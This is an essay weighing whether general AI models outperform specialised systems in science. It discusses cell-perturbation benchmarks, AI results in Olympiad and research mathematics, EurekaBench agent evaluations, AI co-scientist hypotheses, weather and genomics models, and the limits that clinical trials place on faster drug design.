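Bunne and colleagues propose training a neural network on measurements of cells instead of writing out the reactions. The network would turn data on molecules, cells and tissues into lists of numbers, with similar biological states getting similar numbers. Smaller networks, which they call virtual instruments, would take those numbers as input. One might predict how a dose of a drug would change a healthy cell's numbers, and another might use a cell's numbers to produce a simulated microscope image. They admit that such a model might predict what a cell does without identifying the mechanism.

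They also want the model to estimate the uncertainty of its predictions and propose experiments where that uncertainty is highest. This gives experimental design, one of the jobs that seemed to need broad judgment, something close to a clear objective: choosing the measurement that will improve the model most. That objective helps only after people have decided what the model is for.

Most tests so far concern perturbation prediction. Biologists use CRISPR, a gene-editing technology, to turn a gene up or down, then measure the activity of thousands of other genes in each cell. A model must predict those measurements for changes that were not in its training data. Many of the models tested are single-cell foundation models, which researchers train on data from millions of cells and then adapt to particular tasks. Despite the name, they are specialised systems, since they handle only cell data.

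Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested five foundation models and two other deep-learning models. In one task, the models had to predict what happens when biologists turn up two genes at once. The data covered 100 single genes and 124 pairs in a line of human leukaemia cells. The models trained on all the single genes and half the pairs, then predicted the other 62 pairs. The researchers repeated this with five random splits, and measured the error over the 1,000 most active genes as the distance between the predicted and observed activity:

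error = √ Σ (predicted − observed)²

Every deep-learning model had a substantially larger error than an additive rule that involves no learning and simply adds the separate effects of the two genes.

Adding the separate effects of two genes misses the cases that interest biologists most, where the combined effect isn't what either gene alone would suggest. The data contained 5,035 such cases among 124,000 combinations of gene pair and measured gene. None of the models found them better than a rule that always predicts no change from an untreated cell. The models mostly predicted that a pair's combined effect would be weaker than the sum, and rarely identified cases where it was stronger.

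Another task was to predict the effect of altering a single gene that was absent from the training data. No deep-learning model consistently did better than a simple linear model, or even than predicting the average of all the altered cells in the training data. The most accurate method was a linear model first trained on gene-altering experiments in a different cell line. Training on large collections of unaltered cells gave only a small benefit. The obvious way to improve these predictions is therefore to do more gene-altering experiments.

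The study covered only four datasets, but the researchers asked the models' developers to check their code, and other groups found similar results. Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), of the drug company Pfizer, also found that a simple baseline outperformed the best deep-learning methods (*Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*). *Systema*, a comparison on ten datasets, found that predicting average responses worked about as well as using leading models.

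### How a useless prediction can score well

An average does so well, even though it gives the same prediction for every gene, because many alterations have some effects in common, such as a general stress response. Those shared effects can dominate the score.

Suppose biologists measure the activity of four genes. Altering gene X or gene Y produces the same stress response in genes 1 and 2, but altering X also raises gene 3, and altering Y also raises gene 4. The average predictor predicts only the stress response. A second model underestimates the stress response but correctly predicts that altering X raises gene 3.

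| Measured gene | True effect of altering X | True effect of altering Y | Average predictor, for X or Y | Second model, for X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +6 | +6 | +6 | +4 |
| 2 | −6 | −6 | −6 | −4 |
| 3 | +2 | 0 | 0 | +2 |
| 4 | 0 | +2 | 0 | 0 |

For X, the average predictor is wrong only about gene 3, by 2, so its error is 2. The second model is wrong by 2 on both gene 1 and gene 2, so its error is √8, or about 2.8. The average predictor scores better, and its predictions have a correlation of 0.98 with the truth. But it gives identical answers for X and Y, so a biologist who wants to raise gene 3 learns nothing from it, whereas the second model would point to the right gene.

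A better score might measure whether each prediction is closer to the right alteration than to the wrong ones. The second model would pass, because its prediction is 2.8 from the truth about X and 4 from the truth about Y. The average predictor would fail, because it is equally far from both. But this score is also flawed, because a model that made the absurd prediction of +200 for gene 3 and no other change would pass.

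The Arc Institute, a non-profit laboratory in California, uses several scores together. In June 2025 it released State, a model trained on more than 100 million cells whose genes or surroundings experimenters had altered. Arc reported that on large datasets State was over 30 per cent better than earlier models at distinguishing the effects of different alterations. The same month it announced the Virtual Cell Challenge, a contest similar to CASP with a top prize of $100,000. Entrants had to predict how silencing particular genes affects human embryonic stem cells. The contest scored whether a prediction identified the genes whose activity changed, whether it was closer to the effect of the right alteration than to the effects of others, and how large its average error was.

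More recent results are mixed. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a review, reports that foundation models beat the simple rules on some measures in several newer benchmarks, and concludes that the "jury is still out". It advises choosing the measure to suit the intended use. Tests now routinely include the simple rules. *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models*, from 2026, includes averages and linear regression among its baselines, and separately assesses predicted changes in gene activity, which are harder to get right than overall levels.

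So dividing the problem did not remove the messy part. Biologists separated out a task with a clear objective, but then had to work out whether that objective measured anything they wanted. Their first attempts to do so were poor. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found that one leading model's developers had compared it with a linear model that was easy to beat because it apparently predicted no change for every new gene. But people found these flaws themselves, using ordinary statistics.

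### A language model that proposed a drug

C2S-Scale, from researchers at Google and Yale University, is the best case for using a general model in cell biology. It turns a cell into a sentence by listing its genes' names in order of activity. The researchers took Gemma, a language model Google had trained on ordinary text, and trained it further on these sentences and on writing about biology. The largest version, released in October 2025, has 27 billion adjustable numbers.

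They used it to look for a drug that would make tumours more visible to the immune system. Cells display fragments of their proteins on their surface, and immune cells check these fragments for signs of disease. Many tumours display too few. The researchers wanted a drug that would increase the display only where a weak immune signal was already present, so they simulated more than 4,000 drugs with and without that signal. The model picked out silmitasertib, predicting a strong effect with the signal and little without it. In a laboratory test on a type of human cell absent from the model's training data, silmitasertib had no effect alone, but raised the display by about 50 per cent when combined with a low dose of interferon, an immune signalling protein.

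The model made a specific prediction that a laboratory confirmed, which is a harder test than a benchmark. This is still one result in cultured cells, a long way from a treatment for patients. People also did the messy part of the work. They decided the display of fragments was worth studying, and they turned a vague goal into a ranking of drugs by comparing two settings.

C2S-Scale's drug prediction didn't require general AI. The work does support the use of general *methods*, since the same kind of network can process English and gene lists. Whether it supports general *models* depends on how much Gemma's earlier training on ordinary text contributed. The drug result alone can't show that, so researchers would have to compare the model with an identical network trained only on cell data.

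### Hassabis's route to a virtual cell

Hassabis told Manyika that he had dreamed of a virtual cell for more than twenty years. He wants a simulation realistic enough that scientists could run experiments on it, perhaps orders of magnitude faster than in a laboratory, and use the laboratory only to check the results.

He described the route as a ladder, with AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 3 as the first rungs. The next rung might be a pathway, a chain of interactions among many molecules. A simple whole cell such as yeast might follow, then an organelle (a working compartment inside a cell) from a more complex organism, and eventually an entire organism.

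None of these steps requires general AI. Each needs a larger specialised model and data that may not exist yet. The data are harder to collect for the later steps, because a pathway changes over time, whereas AlphaFold was trained mainly on static structures. Success also becomes harder to define. A yeast model could predict the growth rate correctly but get the response to a drug wrong, and somebody would have to decide whether that counts as success.

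Hassabis and Manyika also discussed a more general reason for optimism. Hassabis observed that most things in nature, from the behaviour of a cell to the shape of a mountain and the orbit of a planet, have a stable structure that evolved and survived over time. He thinks this suggests a pattern that a neural network could learn, and he conjectured that, in the limit, an ordinary computer might be able to simulate or learn most natural systems. His evidence is that AlphaFold finds a protein's shape without trying all the possibilities, and that Google's video models have learned how liquids flow and shadows fall from video alone.

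For cells, the conjecture is plausible up to a point. A bacterium whose life cycle depended on the exact position of every molecule would probably not have survived, and simulations of JCVI-syn3A reproduce the timing of its life cycle while averaging over much of the molecular detail. But cells evolved under the conditions their ancestors met. Tumour cells, and healthy cells exposed to a new combination of drugs, may be in states that natural selection never made stable, and these are often the most important states to predict in medicine.

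The conjecture also leaves open how much data the learning would take. A pattern might be learnable in principle but need more experiments than anyone can afford. AlphaFold had barely enough data, and proteins are much simpler than cells.

If Hassabis is right, there is less need for general AI. A network that can learn the patterns of a cell from enough good data doesn't need to write essays or understand economics. His conjecture is a better argument for paying biologists to collect data and training specialised models on it than for building general AI first. The messy problems that would most need general AI are those where his conjecture fails or where nobody knows which data to collect.

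General AI could still help a great deal with the work around the model. It might suggest what the 87 obscure genes do, propose how the minimal cell separates its chromosomes, or spot a misleading benchmark before a whole field relies on it. Biologists can do these things, but there are few of them and they work slowly. This supports the efficiency version of the argument. The necessity version holds only if there is a part of the problem that people with specialised tools could never solve, and researchers studying cells have not yet found one.

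## Have general models outdone specialised systems in science?

Premise 2 of the two-step argument is that a general AI's ability will carry over to fields its makers did not build it for. The closest thing to a controlled test is in mathematics, where DeepMind attempted the same contest with specialised systems one year and a general model the next.

### The Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad is an annual contest for school pupils, with six hard problems worth seven points each. DeepMind used two systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, on the 2024 problems. AlphaProof works in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. DeepMind used a version of Gemini to translate about a million problems into Lean. AlphaProof then searched for proofs and disproofs, and trained on each one it found. AlphaGeometry 2 combines a language model,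 which suggests points and lines to add to a diagram, with an engine that works out what follows from them.

In 2025 DeepMind used Gemini Deep Think, a mode in which a general model explores several lines of reasoning at once before answering. The details below come from Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) and Luong and Lockhart's *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (2025), except for the 2025 gold threshold, which comes from the Olympiad's results.

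| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| System | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | Gemini Deep Think |
| Problems solved | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Score | 28 of 42 | 35 of 42 |
| Score needed for gold | 29 | 35 |
| Input | Formal language, after experts translated the problems | The official wording |
| Time | Minutes for one problem, up to three days for others | Within the contest's 4.5-hour limit |

Human contestants also scored higher in 2025, so the seven-point gain only moved DeepMind from one point below the gold threshold to exactly on it. The changes in input and time matter more. In 2024 experts had to translate each problem into formal language before the systems could start, whereas in 2025 Gemini read each problem in its original wording and wrote its proof in ordinary mathematical English.

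But the comparison doesn't cleanly separate general systems from specialised ones. Luong and Lockhart's team trained Gemini further on theorem-proving data and gave it a collection of good solutions to other problems and some hints on how to approach Olympiad questions. The specialised systems also drew on general ones. Besides the translator, AlphaProof contained a pre-trained language model, and AlphaGeometry 2's language model was based on Gemini. The problems were different too, and AI had progressed for a year between the two attempts. A fair test would give an updated AlphaProof the 2025 problems under the same time limit.

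AlphaGeometry 2 was also still very good at geometry. In 2024 it solved the geometry problem within 19 seconds of receiving the translation, and *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* reports that it could solve 84 per cent of the contest's geometry problems from the previous 25 years. Neither AlphaGeometry 2 nor AlphaProof could solve the two combinatorics problems in the 2024 contest.

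Two other results make it less likely that the 2025 score was a fluke. OpenAI's model also scored 35 points and solved the same five problems (Willison, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*). In September, an advanced version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached gold-medal level in the finals of a university programming contest. Breuer (2025) reports in *Gemini achieved gold-medal performance at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* that it solved a problem no human team solved.

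### The mathematics of 2026

During 2026, general models began to solve problems that had defeated professional mathematicians for decades, whereas Olympiad problems have known solutions that a talented teenager can find in a few hours. In July, a Claude model resolved the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. OpenAI followed with solutions to ten problems whose main results had seen no progress for at least a decade. The company said it had spent less than $2,000 on each, but Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, pointed out that it did not say how many other problems it had paid for without success.

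OpenAI was more open about its success rate in October, when it released results on 372 problems after trying about 4,000, or roughly 9 per cent. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63 per cent of the 372 as full solutions and 27 per cent as solutions of special cases. Each took, on average, about as much computing as three hours of OpenAI's most expensive chatbot subscription. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers that was arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

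A list of solved problems can mislead if the solvers chose easy ones. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) avoided this by ranking open problems by how often mathematical papers mention them. Of the 100 most-mentioned problems, 32 had been solved in the previous six months, more than in all of 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four.

Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade. Their share in OpenAI's October release was 21 per cent. These figures suggest that AI does not succeed mainly by searching for counterexamples, which can be done by brute force, as had been suspected.

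### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

One of these results, on a logic problem called 3-SAT, shows what the models can do and how much of the work they did. A 3-SAT formula is a list of conditions, each involving three variables that can be true or false. The question is whether some choice of values meets every condition. For example, if the conditions are "x or y or z" and "not x, or not y, or z", making z true meets both. With n variables there are 2^n possible choices, so trying them all for 100 variables would mean checking about 10^30.

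Better algorithms had reduced the work considerably, but each added variable still multiplied the number of steps by some fixed factor. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, this exponential growth was unavoidable in the worst case (Cook, 2026, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*). The hypothesis was that, for some constant δ greater than zero, every algorithm needs at least 2^(δn) steps on some formulas with n variables. Computer scientists had relied on this assumption to show that many other problems were hard.

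*A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) refuted the exponential time hypothesis with an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than n, the number of variables. As an illustration only, if the exponent were n/log₂ n, it would be about n/10 for a thousand variables and n/20 for a million, and it would eventually fall below any fixed fraction of n. The actual algorithm also counts how many choices of values satisfy the formula, which is more than the hypothesis ruled out. The result does not show that 3-SAT is easy, because a running time can grow more slowly than every exponential and still be impractical. Whether P equals NP remains open.

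An internal Claude research model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input, producing 14 million tokens (fragments of text), or perhaps ten million words. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation, and the result has a formal proof in Lean. An internal model at OpenAI independently refuted the hypothesis at about the same time.

### What the proofs show about transfer

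These results are strong evidence for premise 2. Nobody had the answers, so the models could not have reproduced them from their training data. The problems come from most of the broad areas of mathematics, and building a specialised system for each would have taken a huge amount of work. OpenAI credited its August results to an early version of Astra, its next major model, and not to a program built for proofs.

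The mathematician Roman Sauer gives a more specific example in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). His favourite trick is to replace a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave on average over long times. He found the trick, and two papers that had used it, in OpenAI's solutions to two of the October problems that he said could hardly have been further apart. Applying a known method where nobody had thought of using it is close to what Hassabis hoped general AI would do for science.

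One reason for caution is that AI companies train their models on mathematics, as DeepMind did before the 2025 Olympiad. The results show ability carrying over from solved problems to unsolved ones and from one branch of mathematics to another, but they are weaker evidence that it carries over from mathematics to, say, immunology.

Proofs can also be checked. Alpöge announced the Jacobian result on a Sunday afternoon, and others had verified it by the time Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, woke up the next day (Fortune, 2026). Lean makes this checking automatic, which provides a clear objective across all of mathematics. The objective is useful for training as well as testing, because a system can attempt millions of proofs and learn from those that pass. OpenAI failed on nine problems out of ten, but those failures used only computing time. A laboratory that tested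 4,000 hypotheses about Alzheimer's disease to find 372 good ones would need a great deal of money and many years.

Mathematicians had also already judged the 372 problems worth solving and stated each one precisely. A proof checker can confirm that a proof establishes the formal statement it is given, but a person still has to check that the statement means what mathematicians intended and decide whether the question is interesting.

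The practical benefits are also some way off. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results. But in *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) argues that anyone who harps on this misunderstands how mathematics helps the rest of science. He has no doubt that if people understood the new ideas in all 372 papers, they could use them to do new things, some of them useful. This makes human understanding part of the argument's second step, using intelligence to solve everything else. According to its label, humans understand "some parts" of Anthropic's paper on 3-SAT. People can catch up quickly, though. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reported in October that researchers had posted simpler proofs within days.

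### A test with no proof to check

*EurekaBench* (Geng, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) tests whether AI agents can produce this kind of understanding in the empirical sciences. The team worked with ten scientists to write 26 tasks. Ten tasks are in neuroscience, seven are in astrophysics, and the rest are in plasma physics, computer science, geophysics and chemistry. Each begins with an observation that puzzled experts. In one plasma physics task, different models of turbulence predict different power outputs for the same fusion reactor. In one geophysics task, Antarctic ice resists squeezing differently from stretching.

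The agent's job is to find a mechanism that explains the observation. It can run up to 1,000 experiments on a simulator within four hours, and then submits a written explanation, a program that makes predictions from it, and a log of the experiments. Geng and colleagues score the mechanism in three ways. They check whether it respects basic facts of the field, measure how well it predicts data the agent has not seen, and ask a list of yes-or-no questions about what a scientist could learn from it. There are 306 of these insight questions in all. An overall score combines the results:

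score = (prediction points + insight points) / (number of prediction tests + number of insight questions)

A mechanism that contradicts any of the basic facts, which every specialist knows, scores zero. Otherwise, if an agent earns 0.9 and 0.7 of a point on a task's two prediction tests, and its mechanism answers four of the eight insight questions, the score is 5.6 out of 10, or 56 per cent.

| | Predictive accuracy | Insight questions answered | Tasks with basic errors | Overall score |
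|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 47.4% | 42.4% | 15 of 26 | 29.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47.4% | 29.4% | 10 of 26 | 28.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 42.7% | 26.9% | 16 of 26 | 18.4% |
| Human scientists | 48.8% | 69.7% | 0 of 26 | 63.7% |

The best agents predict almost as well as the human scientists' mechanisms but explain much less. This contrasts sharply with mathematics, especially for GPT-6 Astra, since an earlier version had solved the ten problems OpenAI announced in August.

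Specialists who read the logs found four kinds of failure. Agents built explanations on choices they had not justified, such as which neurons to measure. They treated fitting the data as explaining it. In a task about how an animal forages, one agent adjusted the strength of the connections between neurons until the output matched, then presented the adjusted numbers as the mechanism. Agents also noticed doubts without resolving them. Claude Fable 5.1 recognised that one of its results about a fusion reactor might come from a numerical setting in the simulator, but didn't change the setting to find out. Finally, agents stopped when they should have followed up an observation with another experiment. The specialists also saw good habits, such as dropping a proposed mechanism when the evidence contradicted it.

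An extra experiment on two of the tasks suggests that the agents lack a good sense of what is worth finding out. When Geng and colleagues told Claude Fable 5.1 that a good mechanism should also be useful for future research, the contribution of insight to its overall score rose by 10 percentage points on one task and 8 on the other. The gains were 32.5 and 15.8 points when they gave it the insight questions themselves, though they note that real scientists don't get such a list.

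The comparison favours people. Their score comes from the best work anyone has done on each problem, with no four-hour limit, and the insight questions are partly based on that work. An agent that discovered something the specialists had not thought of would get no credit unless the discovery happened to answer one of their questions. But two AI models marked the work, and the specialists thought some of the marks were too generous. A fusion scientist rated Claude Fable 5.1's reactor work above the other submissions the scientist had reviewed, but closer to a master's student's work than a researcher's.

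The size of the gap is therefore uncertain, and it may not last. Three models released within the same year answered increasing shares of the insight questions: Claude Opus 4.8 answered 26.9 per cent, Claude Opus 5 36.2 per cent and Claude Fable 5.1 42.4 per cent. For now, the results show that models with broad knowledge can make predictions in empirical science, but are much less reliable at the judgment that messy problems require. The results don't compare general models with specialised ones, and the agents used specialised software throughout, including a learned model of chemical reactions and a program that simulates fusion plasmas.

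### Hypotheses that met a laboratory

Laboratory tests are harder to pass than simulated ones, because a simulator contains only what its makers put into it. Google's AI co-scientist has passed several laboratory tests. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues described the system, a group of agents built on Gemini, in *Towards an AI co-scientist* (2025). A scientist states a goal in ordinary language, then some agents propose hypotheses and others criticise them. The hypotheses compete in a tournament of paired debates, and the winner of each debate gains rating points, as in chess. Other agents combine and improve the highest-rated hypotheses.

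The tournament uses the model's own judgment as the score because there is no clean objective to measure against. Gottweis and colleagues checked it on a set of difficult science questions with known answers, and higher-rated answers were more often correct. That is reassuring, but the result may not carry over to research at the frontier, where the answers aren't yet known.

The co-scientist proposed existing drugs that might work against acute myeloid leukaemia. Experts picked some of them to test, and several slowed the growth of leukaemia cells in a dish. The co-scientist also suggested targets for treating liver scarring, and drugs aimed at some of these targets reduced scarring in small clusters of human liver cells. These leads are useful but at an early stage, since many drugs that kill cancer cells in a dish fail in patients. People also set the goals and chose which suggestions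 to test.

The best-known test of the co-scientist asked how one family of parasitic DNA gets into so many bacterial species. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had spent years on the question. They had concluded, in work not yet published, that the DNA builds its own virus-like shell and attaches tails taken from different viruses, each of which fits different bacteria. After two days, the co-scientist ranked the same explanation first. New Scientist later reported that the team's own 2023 paper, which was among the material the system received, had already described the DNA using viruses' tails. Penadés said that everything had been published, but in separate pieces. Combining them is a real contribution, and a general model that draws on a wide literature is well placed to make it, but it is a smaller step than coming up with the mechanism from nothing.

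A dispute over a discovery that Anthropic announced in September 2026 raises a similar question. The company said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, a bacterial defence system. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that it was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that his team there had shared with Claude. According to CNN's report, *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026), he did not allege deliberate copying but thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told The New York Times that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them.

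If Anthropic is right, the agents independently found something that specialists also considered important, which would be good evidence for premise 2. If Mestre is right about the guidance, people supplied the knowledge of where to look, which a general system could supply itself if premise 2 is true. The public evidence doesn't show who is right. Either way, the function of the system the agents found was still unknown in early October. Searching a database for unusual groups of genes is closer to a task with a clean objective than working out what those genes do, which will take experiments.

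A general system can also run experiments itself if they don't need a laboratory. *Closing the empirical loop* (Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues, 2025) describes one that carried out three psychology studies, from hypothesis to finished manuscript. It recruited 288 people online and tested, for example, whether people with a precise visual memory are also good at mentally rotating shapes. It found no measurable link, and the other two studies also found little or no relationship between the abilities they examined. Each project took about 17 hours and $114 of computing, while the participants cost about $4,500. Human researchers had chosen the psychological tests in advance, and most of the paper's authors work for the company that owns the system. Wehr and colleagues rate its methods as comparable to those of experienced researchers but concede that its theoretical interpretation was weaker,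 which fits the pattern in *EurekaBench*.

In these systems, general models read the literature and propose what to study next, which only scientists used to do. No specialised system does this, so there was no specialised rival for them to beat.

### Where specialised systems still lead

Specialised systems have the advantage where the answer is a large set of numbers and there are good records to learn from, most clearly in weather forecasting. *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2024) compared GenCast, a DeepMind system, with the leading conventional forecast from the European weather centre. GenCast was more accurate on 97.2 per cent of 1,320 measures, and each 15-day forecast took it about eight minutes on a single chip.

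A general model that writes out its answers piece by piece could hardly compete directly with GenCast at weather forecasting, however intelligent it is. GenCast predicts more than 80 quantities at each of about a million points on the globe, so each of the 30 steps in a forecast contains over 80 million numbers. That is nearly six times the number of tokens Claude needed to refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

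In genomics, AlphaGenome takes up to a million letters of DNA as input and predicts how changing one of them will affect gene activity. Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues (2025) report in *AlphaGenome* that the model matched or beat the best other models on 24 of 26 tests of such predictions. Some of those models were built to predict a single kind of measurement, while AlphaGenome predicts many kinds at once. So breadth helped, but it was breadth across genomics tasks that share a structure, as Goldfeder and colleagues would expect.

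Specialised systems also lead in predicting protein structure, and a chatbot gives its best answer about a protein's shape by running AlphaFold. In cell biology, the tests of perturbation prediction showed that even specialised models have had trouble beating simple arithmetic.

These figures are limited evidence for premise 4, which compares general AI with specialised systems. The GenCast study compared its model with a physical simulation, and the AlphaGenome study compared its model with other specialised models. Neither study included Gemini, GPT or Claude. Specialised systems lead in these fields more because of the form of the task and the lack of serious general challengers than because general models have lost to them in tests. That lead could shrink if companies train general models directly on weather records or DNA, as they already do with images.

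### General models with specialised tools

Scientists can increasingly combine general models with specialised systems. Jedlička sorts scientific AI into specialised systems, assistants, agents and laboratories that combine AI with robots, but adds that the categories overlap. AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind announced in May 2025, is an example of such a combination.

AlphaEvolve uses Gemini to improve computer programs. A person supplies a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that runs each candidate program and returns a score. Gemini suggests changes, the evaluator scores the results, and the system builds on the better programs in the next round.

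One of AlphaEvolve's results allows a second like-for-like comparison between DeepMind systems. Multiplying two four-by-four grids of numbers takes 64 multiplications by the school method and 49 by a method Volker Strassen published in 1969. AlphaTensor, a specialised DeepMind system from 2022, reduced this to 47, but only in an arithmetic limited to the numbers 0 and 1. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) reports a method with 48 multiplications that also works for ordinary and complex numbers. A system built on a general model therefore found a result that the specialised system had not. AlphaEvolve also found a better way to schedule jobs in Google's data centres, a problem AlphaTensor could not have attempted, which recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's computing capacity.

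AlphaEvolve is general in that it can search among almost any programs, but every use of it requires an evaluator, which is code that scores the candidates. Yao and colleagues attribute the success of AlphaTensor and similar programs to limited search spaces and reliable objectives, and AlphaEvolve has removed the first restriction more than the second. Nobody can yet write an evaluator for claims about what a gene does or what causes a disease.

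Other agents, such as those in *EurekaBench*, operate existing specialised software instead of producing a specialised solution. A chemist's agent might read the literature, choose a protein, call AlphaFold to get its shape and pass the result to another program that tests how drugs fit. If it succeeds, both the general model and the specialised software deserve credit, and we can divide it by considering what would happen without each. The general model has taken over some of the chemist's work but none of AlphaFold's. A chemist could run the same programs more slowly without the agent, but the agent would have no accurate structure without AlphaFold.

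This only partly supports the efficiency version of the argument. The earlier break-even point of 67 problems assumed that the general system could do without specialised ones. Suppose instead that each new field still needs its own specialised tool, and that general models halve the tool's cost from 2 units to 1 by writing the code. Adapting the general model adds 0.5, so the general route costs 1.5 per problem and saves 0.5. It would then take 200 problems to recover the 100 units spent on building general AI. If general models did not make the tools cheaper, the general route would never recover that spending, although it might still be worth having for the scientists' time it saved.

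General models that call specialised tools don't support the claim that general AI is necessary for solving other problems, since people can operate the same tools. They count slightly against the claim that general AI is sufficient, because a model that has to call AlphaFold depends on the decades of measurements used to train it. In a new field with no such records, somebody would have to collect them before either kind of system could do much.

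## Is a shortage of intelligence what holds science back?

Premise 3 looks strongest in mathematics. General models solved 32 of the 100 most-mentioned open problems in six months without new instruments or measurements, so the main obstacle to solving those problems must have been a lack of mathematical ability. Other sciences also need things that thinking can't supply. A biologist with a good idea about a disease still has to wait for cells to grow, a grant to arrive, patients to volunteer and a regulator to read the results.

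### The rival explanations

Some fields are short of usable data. Channing and Ghosh write that laboratories store their results in incompatible formats and that institutions give no career rewards for the tedious work of tidying them up, although a good dataset can stay useful for decades. More intelligence would solve part of this problem, since a general model can convert the files, but it can't convert data that a laboratory refuses to share.

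Economists have found that research needs more and more people to keep up its pace. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020) estimated that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Supporters of the argument can say that if each advance takes more thought than the last, science would benefit from a machine that supplies thought cheaply. Critics can reply that the extra researchers only kept the pace from falling, so extra machines may run into the same diminishing returns.

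The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue in *Could AI Slow Science?* (2025) that AI might even slow scientific progress. They distinguish progress from the production of papers, which has grown faster. If the limit is the time people need to read, check and build on each other's work, producing papers faster only adds to the backlog.

Jeannot (2026), in *The Industrialization of Research*, also expects machine-written papers to overwhelm peer review, though he thinks AI has real advantages, including the ability to explore many hypotheses in parallel. He also warns that if an AI system can do in hours what takes a doctoral student three years, universities may train fewer students, and eventually there may be too few experts to correct the system's mistakes.

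AI could do some of the checking. It already does in mathematics, with the help of Lean, but the specialists in *EurekaBench* thought some of the AI markers' scores were too generous. Even a correct prediction may be hard to build on. Channing and Ghosh describe a model that accurately predicted the paths of planets but had learned forces that did not match Newton's.

### How much would faster design speed up a drug?

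Drug development is a useful test of premise 3 because the thinking and the waiting mostly happen at different stages. Chemists and their software design a molecule, then doctors give it to people and see what happens. A new drug typically spends seven years in human testing, according to an MIT Technology Review article summarised in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Suppose that design takes another three, so a whole programme takes ten. If AI makes design s times faster and changes nothing else, then

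speed-up = 10 / (3/s + 7)

Making design 100 times faster cuts it from three years to eleven days. But the ten-year programme still takes 7.03 years, so it is only about 1.4 times as fast. Even instant design would make it only 10/7, or about 1.43, times as fast.

Better design might also raise the share of candidates that succeed. If that share doubles, each programme produces twice as many drugs on average, and output rises to about 2.8 times its original level (2 × 1.42). Halving the length of trials would have the same effect on output and get each drug to patients sooner.

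| Change | Years per programme | Successful drugs per year of work, compared with now |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1 |
| Design 100 times faster | 7.03 | 1.4 |
| Faster design, and twice as many candidates succeed | 7.03 | 2.8 |
| Faster design, and trials take half as long | 3.53 | 2.8 |
| All three | 3.53 | 5.7 |

Success rates have much more room to improve than design times. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) gives the US Food and Drug Administration's figures for each phase of human trials. About 70 per cent of drugs pass Phase 1, which tests safety and dose in 20 to 100 people. About 33 per cent pass Phase 2, which looks for signs that the drug works in up to several hundred patients. Between 25 and 30 per cent pass Phase 3, which involves up to 3,000 patients. At these rates, six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter trials get through all three phases.

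Perfect design could therefore raise output about fifteenfold through success rates alone, whereas instant design would raise it by less than half. It is reasonable to hope for large gains if AI can find the right molecules, but only modest ones if it just finds molecules faster.

The calculation slightly understates the benefit of faster design, because companies abandon most failures before Phase 3. If the three phases take one, two and four years, the average programme, including failures, takes 6.3 years, nearly half of it spent on design. With design 100 times faster, a company could try about 1.9 times as many candidates in the same time.

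But the company would need enough money and patients to test them all, and anyone waiting for a successful drug would still wait seven years. Pearlman's *The Power of the Gatekeeper* (2026) compares AI drug companies to sports cars queuing for a toll booth with one slow lane. It reports that the biotech investor Bruce Booth, who believes in AI, expects an abundance of drug candidates to worsen the industry's productivity problems.

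### Isomorphic Labs

Isomorphic Labs, which Hassabis founded in 2021 and still runs, is his most direct attempt to solve the medical part of "everything else". Its main product is IsoDDE, a drug design engine made up of several AI models. They predict a protein's shape, how tightly a molecule will bind to it and where the protein might have an undiscovered pocket that a drug could fit into, according to pharmaphorum's *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn in massive third round* (2026). In February 2026 the company reported that IsoDDE was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a difficult test of predicting how proteins and small molecules fit together.

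Drug companies usually screen between 100,000 and a billion compounds, out of perhaps 10^60 that could be drugs. 新智元's *哈萨比斯嫡系交卷！AI用几天打穿10的60次方化学宇宙，制药业迎“iPhone时刻* (2026) enthusiastically reports a claim by Max Jaderberg, president of the company behind IsoDDE, that the system can search this larger space in days, where traditional methods take years. IsoDDE can't examine 10^60 molecules one by one, so it must rely on learned patterns to decide where to look, as AlphaFold does with protein shapes.

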